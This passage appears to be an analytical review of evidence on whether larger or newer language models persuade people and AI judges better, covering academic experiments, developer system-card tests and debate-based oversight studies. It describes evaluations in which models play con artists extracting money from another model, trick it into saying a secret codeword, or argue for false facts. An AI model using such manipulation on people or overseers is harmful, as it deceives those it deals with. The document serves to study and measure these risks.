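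This is some evidence against the idea that larger models are more persuasive because they supply more facts. But the team did not assign strategies at random, so the direction of causation is unclear. For example, a chatbot is more likely to suggest signing a petition to someone it has already persuaded.

### Does general capability explain the gains?

Chen and colleagues conclude that "recent gains in general LLM capabilities drive a substantial increase" in political persuasiveness. Their main evidence is that the newer models clearly beat campaign ads, whereas an older Claude model in their earlier study did not differ significantly from the ads.

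The inference is weak because a non-significant result for the older model and a significant one for the newer model do not show that persuasiveness increased. The older model may have been slightly better than the ads in a study too small to detect the difference. The two studies also had different participants, and the earlier sample was more conservative. The new experiment did not include the older model, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

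The ranking of companies doesn't follow capability either. Chen and colleagues note that Grok 4 scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. That was about twice the score of o3, an OpenAI model released three months earlier, yet Grok 4 was the least persuasive model in November.

Model size probably doesn't explain the gap between companies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinion by 4.1 pp more than Grok 4 did. At 1.59 pp per tenfold increase in compute, a gap that large would take about 400 times as much compute, far more than the likely difference between two frontier models of the same year. Differences in post-training are a more plausible cause. Grok-3 also finished behind OpenAI's best models in the UK experiments, which were a separate research programme.

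### A rough test of old against new

Both of Chen and colleagues' experiments included Grok 4, which allows a rough comparison of old and new models. Because the model was nominally the same, any change in its effect between August and November must come mostly from the participants and the design. Subtracting that change from the change in effect between each other company's old and new models gives an estimate of how much the new models improved.

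On the minimum wage, for example, GPT-4.1 shifted opinion by 13.0 pp in August and GPT-5 shifted it by 17.3 pp in November, a gain of 4.3 pp. Grok 4's effect grew by 2.5 pp over the same period. Subtracting that leaves 1.9 pp for the new model, after rounding. The table gives the same calculation for all three companies, using the side the chatbots argued in August.

| Change of model | Minimum wage | Tuition | Average |
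|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | 0.7 pp | 6.8 pp | 3.7 pp |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3 | 0.0 pp | 3.5 pp | 1.7 pp |
| GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 | 1.9 pp | 0.6 pp | 1.2 pp |

The average gain is 2.2 percentage points, with an interval of very roughly −0.3 to 4.7. This is some evidence that newer models are more persuasive, but more than half of the gain comes from Claude on a single issue.

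The calculation assumes that the change of participants added the same number of points to every model's effect. The November participants all initially disagreed with the chatbot, while some August participants already agreed with it and had less room to move toward its position. If the change instead multiplied every model's effect by the same factor, the average gain would be 1.9 pp.

Even if a gain of 2 pp is real, Chen and colleagues' data can't separate the effect of size from the effects of other changes between models, and they did not set out to estimate it. Gemini 2.5 Flash belongs to Google's line of smaller, cheaper models, so the move to Gemini 3 may include a large increase in parameters. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in its post-training and its ability to reason at length before replying.

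### Choice of model in three elections

Comparing results across experiments is risky because the setting can matter more than the model. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for one of two leading candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100. The effect is the difference in ratings between people whose chatbot supported one candidate and people whose chatbot supported the other, so it includes persuasion toward both candidates.

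The gap was 2.9 pp among 2,306 Americans, but 10.0 pp among 1,530 Canadians and 9.9 pp among 2,118 Poles when the chatbots used their standard prompt. The American chatbot combined GPT-4o with web search, so it was not obviously less capable of persuasion. The difference more likely arose because the American candidates were better known and opinions about them were more fixed. Someone who compared the American and Canadian results without knowing this could easily conclude that AI had become three times as persuasive within a year.

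The Canadian and Polish experiments also compared models. In Canada, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned people to a GPT, DeepSeek or Llama model, and in Poland to GPT or DeepSeek. No model was significantly more persuasive than another:

| Comparison with GPT | Difference in the gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Canada | −0.4 pp | −6.8 to 6.0 |
| Llama, Canada | −2.4 pp | −8.5 to 3.7 |
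| DeepSeek, Poland | 3.7 pp | −2.5 to 10.0 |

These intervals are too wide to show that the models were equal. The experiments had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 9 pp, almost as large as the whole effect. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 pp in each direction, it widens a gap of this kind by only about 3.2 pp, so the experiments could have missed the effect of size.

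The content of the chatbots' messages mattered much more than the choice of model. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbots to avoid facts and evidence, the gap shrank by 5.9 pp in Canada and 7.7 pp in Poland.

Lin and colleagues used 12 models only to write opening replies to 400 of the American participants' statements, and another AI system then checked the replies for accuracy. No participants saw the replies, so they can't show which of the 12 models was most persuasive. Chen and colleagues mistakenly describe this work as a test of persuasion with 12 models.

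### Older studies and the missing time trend

Pooling older studies doesn't settle whether newer models are more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* covers studies found up to May 2025, and the newest model in it is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across 12 comparisons, AI and human persuaders were almost equally persuasive, with a difference of 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI (interval −0.05 to 0.09).

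The researchers also added the comparisons in date order to see how the average changed. Early studies tended to find humans more persuasive, and later ones brought the average to about zero. Models may have improved, but the researchers note that later studies also used conversations and personalisation more often.

In one of their analyses, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 even did better against humans than GPT-4 models did, by 0.22 standard deviations after adjusting for format and topic. This is very unlikely to mean that the older models were better persuaders. The analysis estimates six quantities from 12 data points, and the researchers warn that it may fit noise. The effects of model and format are also very hard to separate, because all the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 comparisons used static messages and all the Claude ones used conversations. Only the GPT-4 studies, with four comparisons in total, included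 both formats. Each comparison is also relative to that study's own human persuaders, so a model can score well because the people it competed with were unpersuasive.

Government testing doesn't provide a time trend for persuasion either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* plots most abilities against release date. It includes an estimate, for example, that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles about every eight months. But its persuasion figure plots each model's effect against its pre-training compute, using the same two groups of models as the UK conversation experiments.

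The UK AI Security Institute says that persuasiveness increases with scale, both for models that researchers chat-tuned and for models that companies post-trained. The evidence for the second group is weak, because the estimated increase with scale in the UK experiments was close to zero and very uncertain. The institute also expects future gains to come more from better post-training than from larger models. If so, release date and size will become steadily worse predictors of which model is most persuasive.

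### Compute spent while answering

Pre-training compute doesn't include the computation a model uses when it replies. Developers can increase that computation by letting the model reason at length before it answers, or by generating several drafts and sending the best one. Few persuasion studies have examined either method, and the clearest evidence is on generating several drafts.

In the UK experiments, choosing among candidate replies increased the Llama models' persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points. At the measured rates of improvement, achieving the same gain by making the models larger would take roughly 20 to 30 times the pre-training compute. Choosing replies required data as well as extra computation, because the model that chose them was trained on data showing which conversations had changed people's minds.

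More drafts should help, but by less and less. If the drafts' true effects follow a bell curve, the expected gain from choosing among k drafts is approximately

gain = r × s × m(k)

where s is the standard deviation of the drafts' effects, r is the correlation between the chooser's predictions and the true effects, and m(k) is how many standard deviations the best of k drafts lies above the average. The value of m is 1.54 for 10 drafts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

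For static messages, s was about 3.4 pp. A perfect chooser would gain about 5.3 pp from 10 drafts and 8.6 pp from 100. A more realistic chooser, with an illustrative correlation of 0.3, would gain 1.6 pp from 10 drafts and 2.6 pp from 100. Improving the chooser would therefore help more than generating more drafts.

There is only indirect evidence on whether reasoning makes models more persuasive. GPT-5 can reason before it replies and GPT-4.1 can't, but in the rough test above GPT-5 was only 1.2 pp more persuasive, a difference well within the noise. Grok 4 is also a reasoning model, and it was the least persuasive in November. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because Chen and colleagues did not vary how long the models reasoned, and the models differ in many other ways. A direct test would randomly assign people to the same model with reasoning turned on or off,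 and would hold reply speed constant, since longer reasoning also makes people wait longer.

The UK AI Security Institute warns that its tests in general may underestimate what models can do, partly because it does not maximise the computation models use when answering. Most persuasion experiments probably have the same limitation because they test models at ordinary settings, while a well-funded campaign could pay for many drafts of every reply.

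## What have AI developers measured, and does it agree with academic results?

Developers know the exact sizes of their closed models, which academic researchers have to guess, so they could measure how persuasiveness changes with size better than anyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published persuasion tests, and their results agree with academic findings that newer models generally persuade better. But neither company published its models' sizes, and OpenAI mostly reported scores that don't convert to percentage points, so nobody can use these results to calculate how much persuasiveness changes with size.

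### Anthropic's five Claude models

Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (April 2024) compared five models from three generations in two classes. The compact class, which is smaller and cheaper to run, contained Claude Instant 1.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. The frontier class contained Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus.

The team picked 28 topics on which few people have fixed views, such as content moderation and the ethics of space exploration, and wrote two opposing claims on each, 56 in total. Each model argued for every claim in about 250 words under four prompts. One prompt asked for a compelling case, one asked the model to write as an expert persuader, one asked for logical reasoning, and one allowed the model to invent facts and sources. Three people also wrote an argument for each claim, with a bonus for the most persuasive author.

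Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated it again. Persuasiveness is the average change in rating. One point on this scale equals 16.7 percentage points on a 0 to 100 scale. The study had 3,832 participants, and three people rated each argument.

As a control, some participants read Claude 2's arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. Their ratings barely changed. But people are surer of such facts than of their opinions, so this check can't rule out that participants raised their ratings on matters of opinion to seem cooperative, a possibility Anthropic acknowledges. Such a bias would inflate every model's score by a similar amount, so comparisons between models should still be sound.

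In both classes, each new generation was more persuasive than the one before. Claude 3 Opus scored highest of the five models and Claude Instant 1.2 lowest. The human-written arguments scored higher than Opus, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic describes a scaling trend in which persuasiveness increases "as models get larger and more capable".

The trend across model generations consists of only three steps, one in the compact class and two in the frontier class. If generation made no difference, chance would still put both classes in the right order about one time in twelve. The steps are also hard to measure. Each model received about 670 ratings (four prompts, 56 claims and three readers per argument). If the changes in rating have a standard deviation of one point, a figure chosen for illustration, the 95% interval for the gap between two models is about ±1.8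 percentage points. The slope for static messages predicts a gap of only 0.87 percentage points when parameters double.

Comparisons between generations, including these, can't isolate the effect of size. Claude 3 Haiku may not even be larger than Claude Instant 1.2, since Anthropic designed both to be fast and cheap. Comparing Haiku with Opus would be more informative, because they belong to the same generation and differ in size.

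### OpenAI's experiments on opinions

OpenAI reports its tests in system cards, which it publishes with new models to describe their abilities and risks. Of these, only the *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) covers experiments that measured how much people's opinions changed.

In the text experiment, participants read articles by GPT-4o, chatted with it, or read articles by human professionals, all on political topics. GPT-4o was not more persuasive than the professionals overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. This put its text just inside "medium" risk under thresholds OpenAI had registered in advance.

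The voice experiment measured the hypothetical party preferences of over 3,800 participants in US states without a competitive Senate race. GPT-4o's audio clips shifted preferences 78% as much as human clips did, and its spoken conversations shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, GPT-4o's effects were 0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips, both close to zero.

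These experiments tested one model at one time, so they can't show a trend. They are still a useful check on OpenAI's other tests, which used ratings and games instead of measuring changes in opinion.

### Percentiles against Reddit arguments

From September 2024, OpenAI's main measure was a percentile based on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, others argue against it, and the original poster marks any reply that changed their mind. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies, and had its models reply to the same posts. Human evaluators then graded each reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, making 3,000 evaluations in total.

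The percentile is the probability that an evaluator rates a randomly chosen model reply above a randomly chosen human one. At 50, the model is as good as the humans in the comparison. OpenAI set the threshold for clearly superhuman performance at 95. The evaluators were onlookers, so the score measures how persuasive the replies looked to them, not whether the replies changed anyone's mind.

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (September 2024) gives persuasiveness scores of 50.2 for GPT-3.5 and 78.1 for GPT-4o. o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, scored 75.7 before safety training and 81.8 after it, so post-training alone raised the score by about 6 points. In the December version of the card, all the then-current models scored between 80 and 90.

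This clustering looks like a plateau, but percentiles compress differences near the top. Suppose that the ratings of model and human replies follow bell curves with the same spread. Then

percentile = 100 × Φ(d / √2)

where d is the gap between the two averages, in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The table shows an invented model whose replies improve by a steady 0.3 standard deviations with every tenfold increase in size.

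| Tenfold increases in size | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap over humans (standard deviations) | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Percentile | 50 | 66 | 80 | 90 | 96 |

The replies improve by the same amount each time, but the first two increases add 16 points and the last two add 6. Scores of 80 to 90 are therefore consistent with either log-linear gains or a ceiling.

The five-point scale also limits how often a model can beat human replies. If 15% of the human replies received the top grade, even a model that always received it would beat a random human reply only 85% of the time. Counting ties as half a win would raise this to 92.5%, still below OpenAI's superhuman threshold.

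OpenAI's scores for the same models also changed between publications. In September, GPT-3.5 scored 50.2, and o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, scored 68.4 before safety training and 69.5 after it. Ars Technica later reported OpenAI's figures as 38 for GPT-3.5 and 77 for o1-mini. A harder set of human replies would normally have lowered both scores, so the ratings probably changed in some other way too. Combining scores from different system cards into one trend line is therefore risky.

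In a second test, people chose the more persuasive of two short political messages written for social media, one by GPT-4o and the other by a newer model. In September, o1-mini won 47% to 48% of the time and o1-preview won 54% after safety training. In December, o1 won 47.1% before safety training. The released version of o1 refused to write the messages because OpenAI had added refusals for political persuasion.

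These win rates are close to what equally persuasive models would produce. In the academic study of static messages, a tenfold increase in parameters added 2.9 percentage points, and the effects of individual messages had a standard deviation of 3.42 points. If people always picked the more persuasive message, a model ten times larger would win about 73% of the time. People's mistakes would move that figure towards 50%, so the test could also hide a real difference. The test's results are also unstable. A month after the December card, OpenAI reported that o1 won 53.3% of comparisons with GPT-4o.

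### Games against another model

OpenAI's remaining tests involve no people. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from GPT-4o, which is given an imaginary $100 and told to use it rationally. Each model plays 1,000 games. In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get GPT-4o to say a secret codeword, and wins only if GPT-4o says it and then can't guess which word it was.

The table combines the two o1 cards with OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (January 2025), *Deep Research System Card* (February 2025) and *GPT-4.5 System Card* (February 2025). Deep research is a system that searches the web and writes reports, but OpenAI turned off its browsing for the games. In cells with two values, the first is from before safety training and the second from after.

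| Model | ChangeMyView percentile | Games with a payment | Share of money obtained | Codeword games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 78.1 | 1.1% | 0.1% | 26.2% |
| o1-mini | 68.4 / 69.5 | 14.8% / 0.7% | 2.1% / 0.1% | 48.1% / 38.9% |
| o1-preview | 75.7 / 81.8 | 25.8% / 11.6% | 4.6% / 3.2% | 49.8% / 49.0% |
| o1 | 80–90 | 24% / 27% | 5% / 4% | about 20 points above GPT-4o |
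| o3-mini | 80–90 | 79% (before) | 9% (before) | 73% (before) |
| Deep research | 80–90 | 36% | 21% | 24% |
| GPT-4.5 | – | 57% | below 21% | 72% |

Larger models did not consistently score higher. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model at the time, but o3-mini, a small model, received payments more often and did about as well at the codeword game. Deep research did worse than GPT-4o at the codeword game, although it was much stronger at most technical tasks.

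Model rankings in the payment game also depend on the measure. GPT-4.5 learned to ask for only $2 or $3, so it often received something but collected less in total than deep research. Dividing each model's share of the money by its share of games with a payment gives an average payment of about $58 for deep research and $11 for o3-mini.

OpenAI inferred from the codeword game that "model intelligence appears to correlate with success". That may be right, but success in the game means fooling GPT-4o, which can behave differently from a person. When Anthropic tried to replace its human participants with models, the models' scores correlated poorly with human judgements.

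### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI uses a policy called the Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The first version covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting autonomously. OpenAI rated every model from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 "medium" for persuasion. In the o1 and o3-mini system cards, it explained that the models fell short of "high" because they matched ordinary human writing but did not outperform top human writers.

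By February 2025, OpenAI had doubts about its persuasion tests. It wrote in the GPT-4.5 and deep research system cards that real persuasion risks also depend on how a campaign personalises its content, how widely it spreads that content and how often people see it. It also argued that deep research was badly suited to mass persuasion because the model was slow and expensive to run. By that argument, a larger model could be more persuasive but less useful for propaganda if it were slower and more expensive to run.

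OpenAI removed persuasion from its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025. Under the 2025 version, the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with 2021 tools, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion risks do not meet these criteria and that many of them need society-wide solutions.

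According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would handle persuasion in three other ways: through its Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave; by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying; and by investigating misuse such as covert influence operations.

The change also ended the regular tests, according to Axios in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Shyam Krishna, who researches AI policy at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators instead of a core risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected to the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He considered the coverage of persuasion one of the best things about the original framework, because similar policies at other companies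 lacked it. He added that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a "research category", its label for risks that need more study before it can track them.

OpenAI's reasoning is stronger on severity than on measurement. Shifting opinion by a few points is far less severe than causing thousands of deaths. But persuasion is among the easier risks to measure, because randomized experiments directly estimate its effect on real people. OpenAI lost little information by dropping its tests, which were mostly poor substitutes for such experiments, but dropping them also removed a reason to develop better ones.

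OpenAI's system cards rated models below "high" on persuasion because they did not outperform top human writers. In the 2026 study with champion debaters, frontier models were more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. Conversation is a different task from writing, but a model with that result might well have met OpenAI's old threshold for "high".

### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

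Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction later in 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its counterpart to OpenAI's policy. The addition sets a "critical capability level", a point at which a model's abilities could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Winsome Marketing's company blog quotes the threshold as covering models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts, causing additional harm "at severe scale".

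A slope in percentage points would not show when a model crosses this threshold. The scaling experiments measure opinions on ordinary policy questions, usually right after a single message or conversation, but the threshold also requires changes in behaviour and severe harm. In the study of political actions described earlier, how much a chatbot shifted people's attitudes poorly predicted whether they acted, so larger models could get steadily better at changing opinions without coming much closer to the threshold.

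*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether recent models would argue for harmful positions, including on radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. The test measured willingness, not skill, so it doesn't show that Gemini is the most persuasive. Gemini 3 Pro did not come first overall in Chen and colleagues' experiments on ordinary policy questions.

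### Where the two bodies of evidence agree

Developer and academic results agree most clearly on Claude 3 Opus, which both Anthropic and the academic study of static messages tested in early 2024. Neither found a significant difference in persuasiveness between its messages and human-written ones. The agreement is more convincing because the two studies used different topics, scales and human writers, though both could have missed a gap of a few points.

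Developers and academics also agree that newer models tend to be more persuasive. GPT-4o scored far above GPT-3.5 when their arguments were compared with Reddit replies, and each generation of Claude was more persuasive than the last. The rough comparison of 2025 models showed a weak trend in the same direction.

Anthropic's results and the UK conversation experiments partly agree on what persuades people. Anthropic found that logic and evidence worked better than emotional language, and the UK experiments found that a prompt for facts and evidence worked best. However, Anthropic's most persuasive prompt allowed invented facts, while telling the largest Llama model to make things up did not significantly change its persuasiveness. These results may differ because readers of a single text can't ask questions about a false claim. Anthropic also explicitly invited its model to use statistics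 and sources, which may have helped whether or not they were real.

### Where they seem to conflict

GPT-4o ranked at the 78th percentile of Reddit users on ChangeMyView but did no better than professional writers in OpenAI's own opinion experiment. The results differ partly because Reddit users are easier to beat than professionals, and partly because the ChangeMyView evaluators judged how persuasive arguments would be to someone else.

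Games can greatly exaggerate differences between models. GPT-4.5 received a payment about 50 times as often as GPT-4o had in the September card, but in the UK experiments its persuasive effect was only about a fifth larger than that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. If GPT-4.5 took 5.5 times as much compute as GPT-4o, as an outside estimate suggests, its win rate in the codeword game rose by about 60 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. That rate could not continue for another tenfold increase, because no model can win more than 100% of games.

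The results on how long persuasion lasts also look contradictory. In OpenAI's voice experiment, the effect had almost vanished after a week, but over a third of the effect of the UK text conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. The voice experiment asked about party preference, which is probably harder to change for long than a view on a single policy. OpenAI's conversations were also initially less persuasive than conversations with a person. Speech may be part of the reason, because it leaves less room for the many factual claims that seem to make models more persuasive in text.

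OpenAI and Anthropic described their models as about as persuasive as humans in 2024 and early 2025, whereas AI was more persuasive than experts in the 2026 study. Both results can be right, because the 2026 study tested later models, and part of their advantage came from being allowed to write long replies quickly.

### Can anyone recover a slope?

Calculating the slope of persuasiveness against model size takes at least two models with known sizes and a measured effect on people's opinions for each. Anthropic released data that lets anyone calculate how much further Opus moved readers than Haiku did, but not how much larger Opus is.

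The estimated slope depends heavily on the missing ratio of parameter counts. Suppose, hypothetically, that Opus moved ratings by 0.2 points (3.3 pp) more than Haiku. The slope would be 3.3 pp per tenfold increase in parameters if Opus had ten times as many, slightly above the academic estimate for static messages, but 1.7 pp if it had 100 times as many. Even with the right ratio, a slope based on only two models would have an uncertainty interval too wide to distinguish between those two values.

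OpenAI's data are even less suited to estimating how persuasiveness changes with model size. The larger o1-preview scored higher than o1-mini, a model from the same line, but OpenAI has published neither model's size. The scores are also percentiles of graded replies, which don't convert to percentage points of opinion change at a fixed rate.

Google DeepMind's 2024 tests of dangerous capabilities came closest in design to the academic studies, because they tested several sizes of Gemini on persuasion tasks with human participants. But Google has not published the parameter counts of the larger Gemini models, so these tests can't be used to estimate how much persuasiveness changes with each tenfold increase in parameters either.

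A developer could fix this without revealing how large its models are. It would need to publish only the ratio of training compute between two or more models with the same post-training, along with their effects on opinion in a randomised experiment. That would also test whether larger models are still more persuasive at the frontier.

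## Do larger models also persuade AI judges better?

OpenAI's games used GPT-4o in place of a human audience. Many researchers now test persuasion on AI judges like this, using a language model's answers or ratings instead of a person's. Larger models persuade AI judges somewhat better in several of these tests, but the gains are small and uneven, and the results often depend more on which model is the judge than on which is the persuader. Tests on AI judges are therefore a poor substitute for tests on people when measuring how fast persuasiveness rises with model size.

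### How the tests work

AI judges are cheap and fast, and they allow experiments that would be unethical with people, such as talking someone out of money. The UK conversation experiments needed almost 77,000 participants to test 19 models. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) put 15 models through nine published tests, with about 37,000 scored attempts, without recruiting anyone. Every model also faced the same judge, which is impossible in an experiment with people. The results are not perfectly repeatable, though. When the team ran part of each test twice, the two rankings of the models correlated at between 0.64 and 0.99 on the eight most reliable tests, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

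In the most common design, the judge states its view, reads or chats with the persuader, and states its view again. One of the nine tests has the judge rate a claim from 1 to 5 before and after an exchange of seven messages:

score = (rating after − rating before) / largest possible change

A judge that moves from 2 to 4 has covered two of the three points available, so the persuader scores 0.67. In other tests, two persuaders argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one, which gives a win rate. In a few tests, the judge only picks the more persuasive of two texts.

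### Does a larger persuader help?

The cleanest comparison of sizes comes from a master's thesis, *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (Roy, 2025), which tested four Qwen1.5 models with 1.8, 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The same model family also appears in both human scaling studies. Each model served as persuader and as judge while playing invented people, such as a Ghanaian fisherman with no formal education. The persuader wrote a paragraph about a propaganda statement, and the judge answered five differently worded questions about the statement before and after reading the paragraph. The score measures how far those answers moved.

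Larger models were little better at persuading AI judges. Against the smallest judge, the 14-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than the 1.8-billion one, and among all nine models in the thesis, the smallest Qwen model ranked above the three larger ones as a persuader. The judge's size made more difference. The 7-billion model was persuaded most, while the 14-billion model was hardly persuaded by other Qwen models.

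Two things weaken this result as evidence against scaling. The model sizes span less than one order of magnitude, and over that range the line for static messages predicts a gain of only about 2.6 pp in persuading people, so a small gain would be expected anyway. Roy's score also does not record the direction of a judge's shift, so a judge that becomes more convinced of the opposite view counts as much as one that is persuaded.

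In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) found that AI judges moved away from the persuader's view in 7% to 15% of cases, depending on the task. They scored this separately from movement towards the persuader. They used seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Two models independently labelled the same text, for instance as sarcastic or literal, and explained why. When they disagreed, one of them saw the other's label and explanation and answered again. The team repeated each step ten times, so a judge that chose "sarcastic" in 2 of 10 tries alone and in 9 of 10 after reading the other model's case had shifted by 0.7.

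Shifts above 0.5 were common. Within each family, the larger model had more influence on average, but mostly because of pairs in which a model argued with a copy of itself. Those pairs are unusual because a model can disagree with itself only on texts that it labelled both ways. When a small model was paired with a large one, this advantage disappeared. The small Gemma and Llama models influenced the larger models in their families about as much as the larger models influenced them, or more, although the small Qwen model had little effect on the large one. Smaller persuaders also caused more hardening, perhaps because their explanations were worse.

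Among the largest models from each family, influence depended more on the judge than on the persuader. The standard deviation of average influence was 0.19 across judges and 0.10 across persuaders. However, these results concern labels rather than opinions, and each judge saw only one message.

Dementaviciute and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini as the judge in every test that needed one. The persuaders ranged from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to frontier models of undisclosed size, so they compared the models' ranking on each test with their scores on two general ability tests instead of with their size. More capable models tended to rank higher on five of the eight reliable tests, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.90. The correlation was −0.04 on MakeMePay, one of OpenAI's games. It was −0.57 on a test of arguing for false facts, because capable models more often declined the task.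 GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false claim in 64% of its paragraphs, but when it argued for the claim, it convinced the judge 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model.

The eight rankings agreed weakly, with an average correlation of 0.25. The average was 0.35 across the ten smaller models, which the team ran on its own machines, and 0.00 across the five frontier models. The tests can separate weak models from competent ones, much as the task-completion score did for static messages, but they rank the frontier models inconsistently. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked in the top two on four of the five tests of ordinary persuasion and in the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation, where it often refused.

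### Are larger models harder to persuade?

The evidence conflicts. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, had seven models try to persuade one another in pairs, on exam questions that the judge had first answered correctly and on matters of opinion. Models that did worse on a mathematics test were easier to persuade, whichever model argued with them, while the persuader's ability made little difference. On the exam questions, letting the judge reason before answering cut the rate of successful persuasion by 3.4 percentage points, or by 10.4 points when the persuader showed its reasoning.

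Studies that look at size rather than ability, however, find no steady pattern. In Roy's thesis, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was the most resistant to persuasion by other Qwen models, but the 1.8-billion-parameter one was more resistant than it to persuaders from all the model families. *Confident but Conflicted* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B was the easiest to sway of four models and that a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model was among the hardest. The paper describes the Llama model as the largest of the four, which is doubtful. GPT-4o, also in the group, was the hardest to sway, and by outside estimates it took about six times as much compute to train as a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

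A judge can be consistent and still easy to persuade. Laustsen and colleagues found that Gemma 27B, which almost always gave the same label in all ten tries, was the most easily swayed of the large models on every task. Consistency and susceptibility had a correlation of 0.61, though this seems to rest on only 12 combinations of model and task.

Knowledge may explain part of the conflict. A model that knows the answer to an exam question has a reason to reject arguments against it, and larger models know more. A judge has much less to go on when deciding whether a short text is sarcastic, and differences between model families may matter more than size on that task. Zhao and colleagues found that models gave way more easily on opinions than on facts, but their weaker models were easier to persuade on both, so knowledge can't be the full explanation.

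### Why the slope depends on the judge

Researchers can vary the size of both the persuader and the judge when the judge is an AI, but only the persuader when the audience is human. The measured slope depends on which model stays fixed. Each cell in the invented grid below gives the judge's shift towards the persuader's side, in points on a 0 to 100 scale.

| Persuader's parameters | Judge: 1 billion | Judge: 10 billion | Judge: 100 billion |
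|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 10 billion | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| 100 billion | 14 | 11 | 8 |

Every cell follows the same formula, with sizes in billions of parameters:

shift = 10 + 2 × log₁₀(persuader size) − 3 × log₁₀(judge size)

Each tenfold increase in the persuader's size adds 2 points when the judge stays the same (down a column), and each tenfold increase in the judge's size subtracts 3 when the persuader stays the same (along a row). Someone who tested each model on a copy of itself would see only the diagonal, 10, 9 and 8, and would conclude that larger models persuade slightly worse. The diagonal falls because the judge's growing resistance outweighs the gain from a larger persuader.

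In three of the nine tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted, the original version had each model persuade a copy of itself, which mixes the model's persuasiveness with its resistance to persuasion. For that reason, they replaced the copy with the fixed judge. A developer that always uses its newest model as the judge would have the same problem over time. People do not become harder to persuade when a company trains a larger model, so the columns of the grid, where the judge stays the same, correspond to the human experiments.

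Real judges also probably don't all reward size equally, as the formula assumes they do. Debate experiments suggest that the gain from a better persuader depends on how capable the judge is. In the best known experiment, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) gave judges questions about a science-fiction story that the judges could not read. Two persuaders that could read it argued for opposite answers over three rounds and could show the judge verified quotations. The team made 20 debaters from four models, some strengthened by choosing the best of several drafts, and gave them Elo ratings based on wins. The underlying model predicted a debater's rating better than the drafting method did, and GPT-4-Turbo was ahead of the other models.

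The team then gave the same debates to different judges. The debaters' ratings spread furthest apart under the strongest judge, GPT-4-Turbo, because it could better tell good arguments from bad. A wider spread means that the same improvement in arguing wins more debates. If a study tested persuaders of several sizes on several judges, the effect of size would probably differ by judge, and a weak judge could make a real gain from size look negligible.

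When a single model argued for one answer, right or wrong, making it more persuasive made GPT-4-Turbo a less accurate judge. But in two-sided debates, more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because skill helped the debater arguing for the correct answer more than its opponent. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but the gain was much smaller. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues found that greater general ability clearly improved judges but barely helped debaters, which they attribute to the debaters working against each other.

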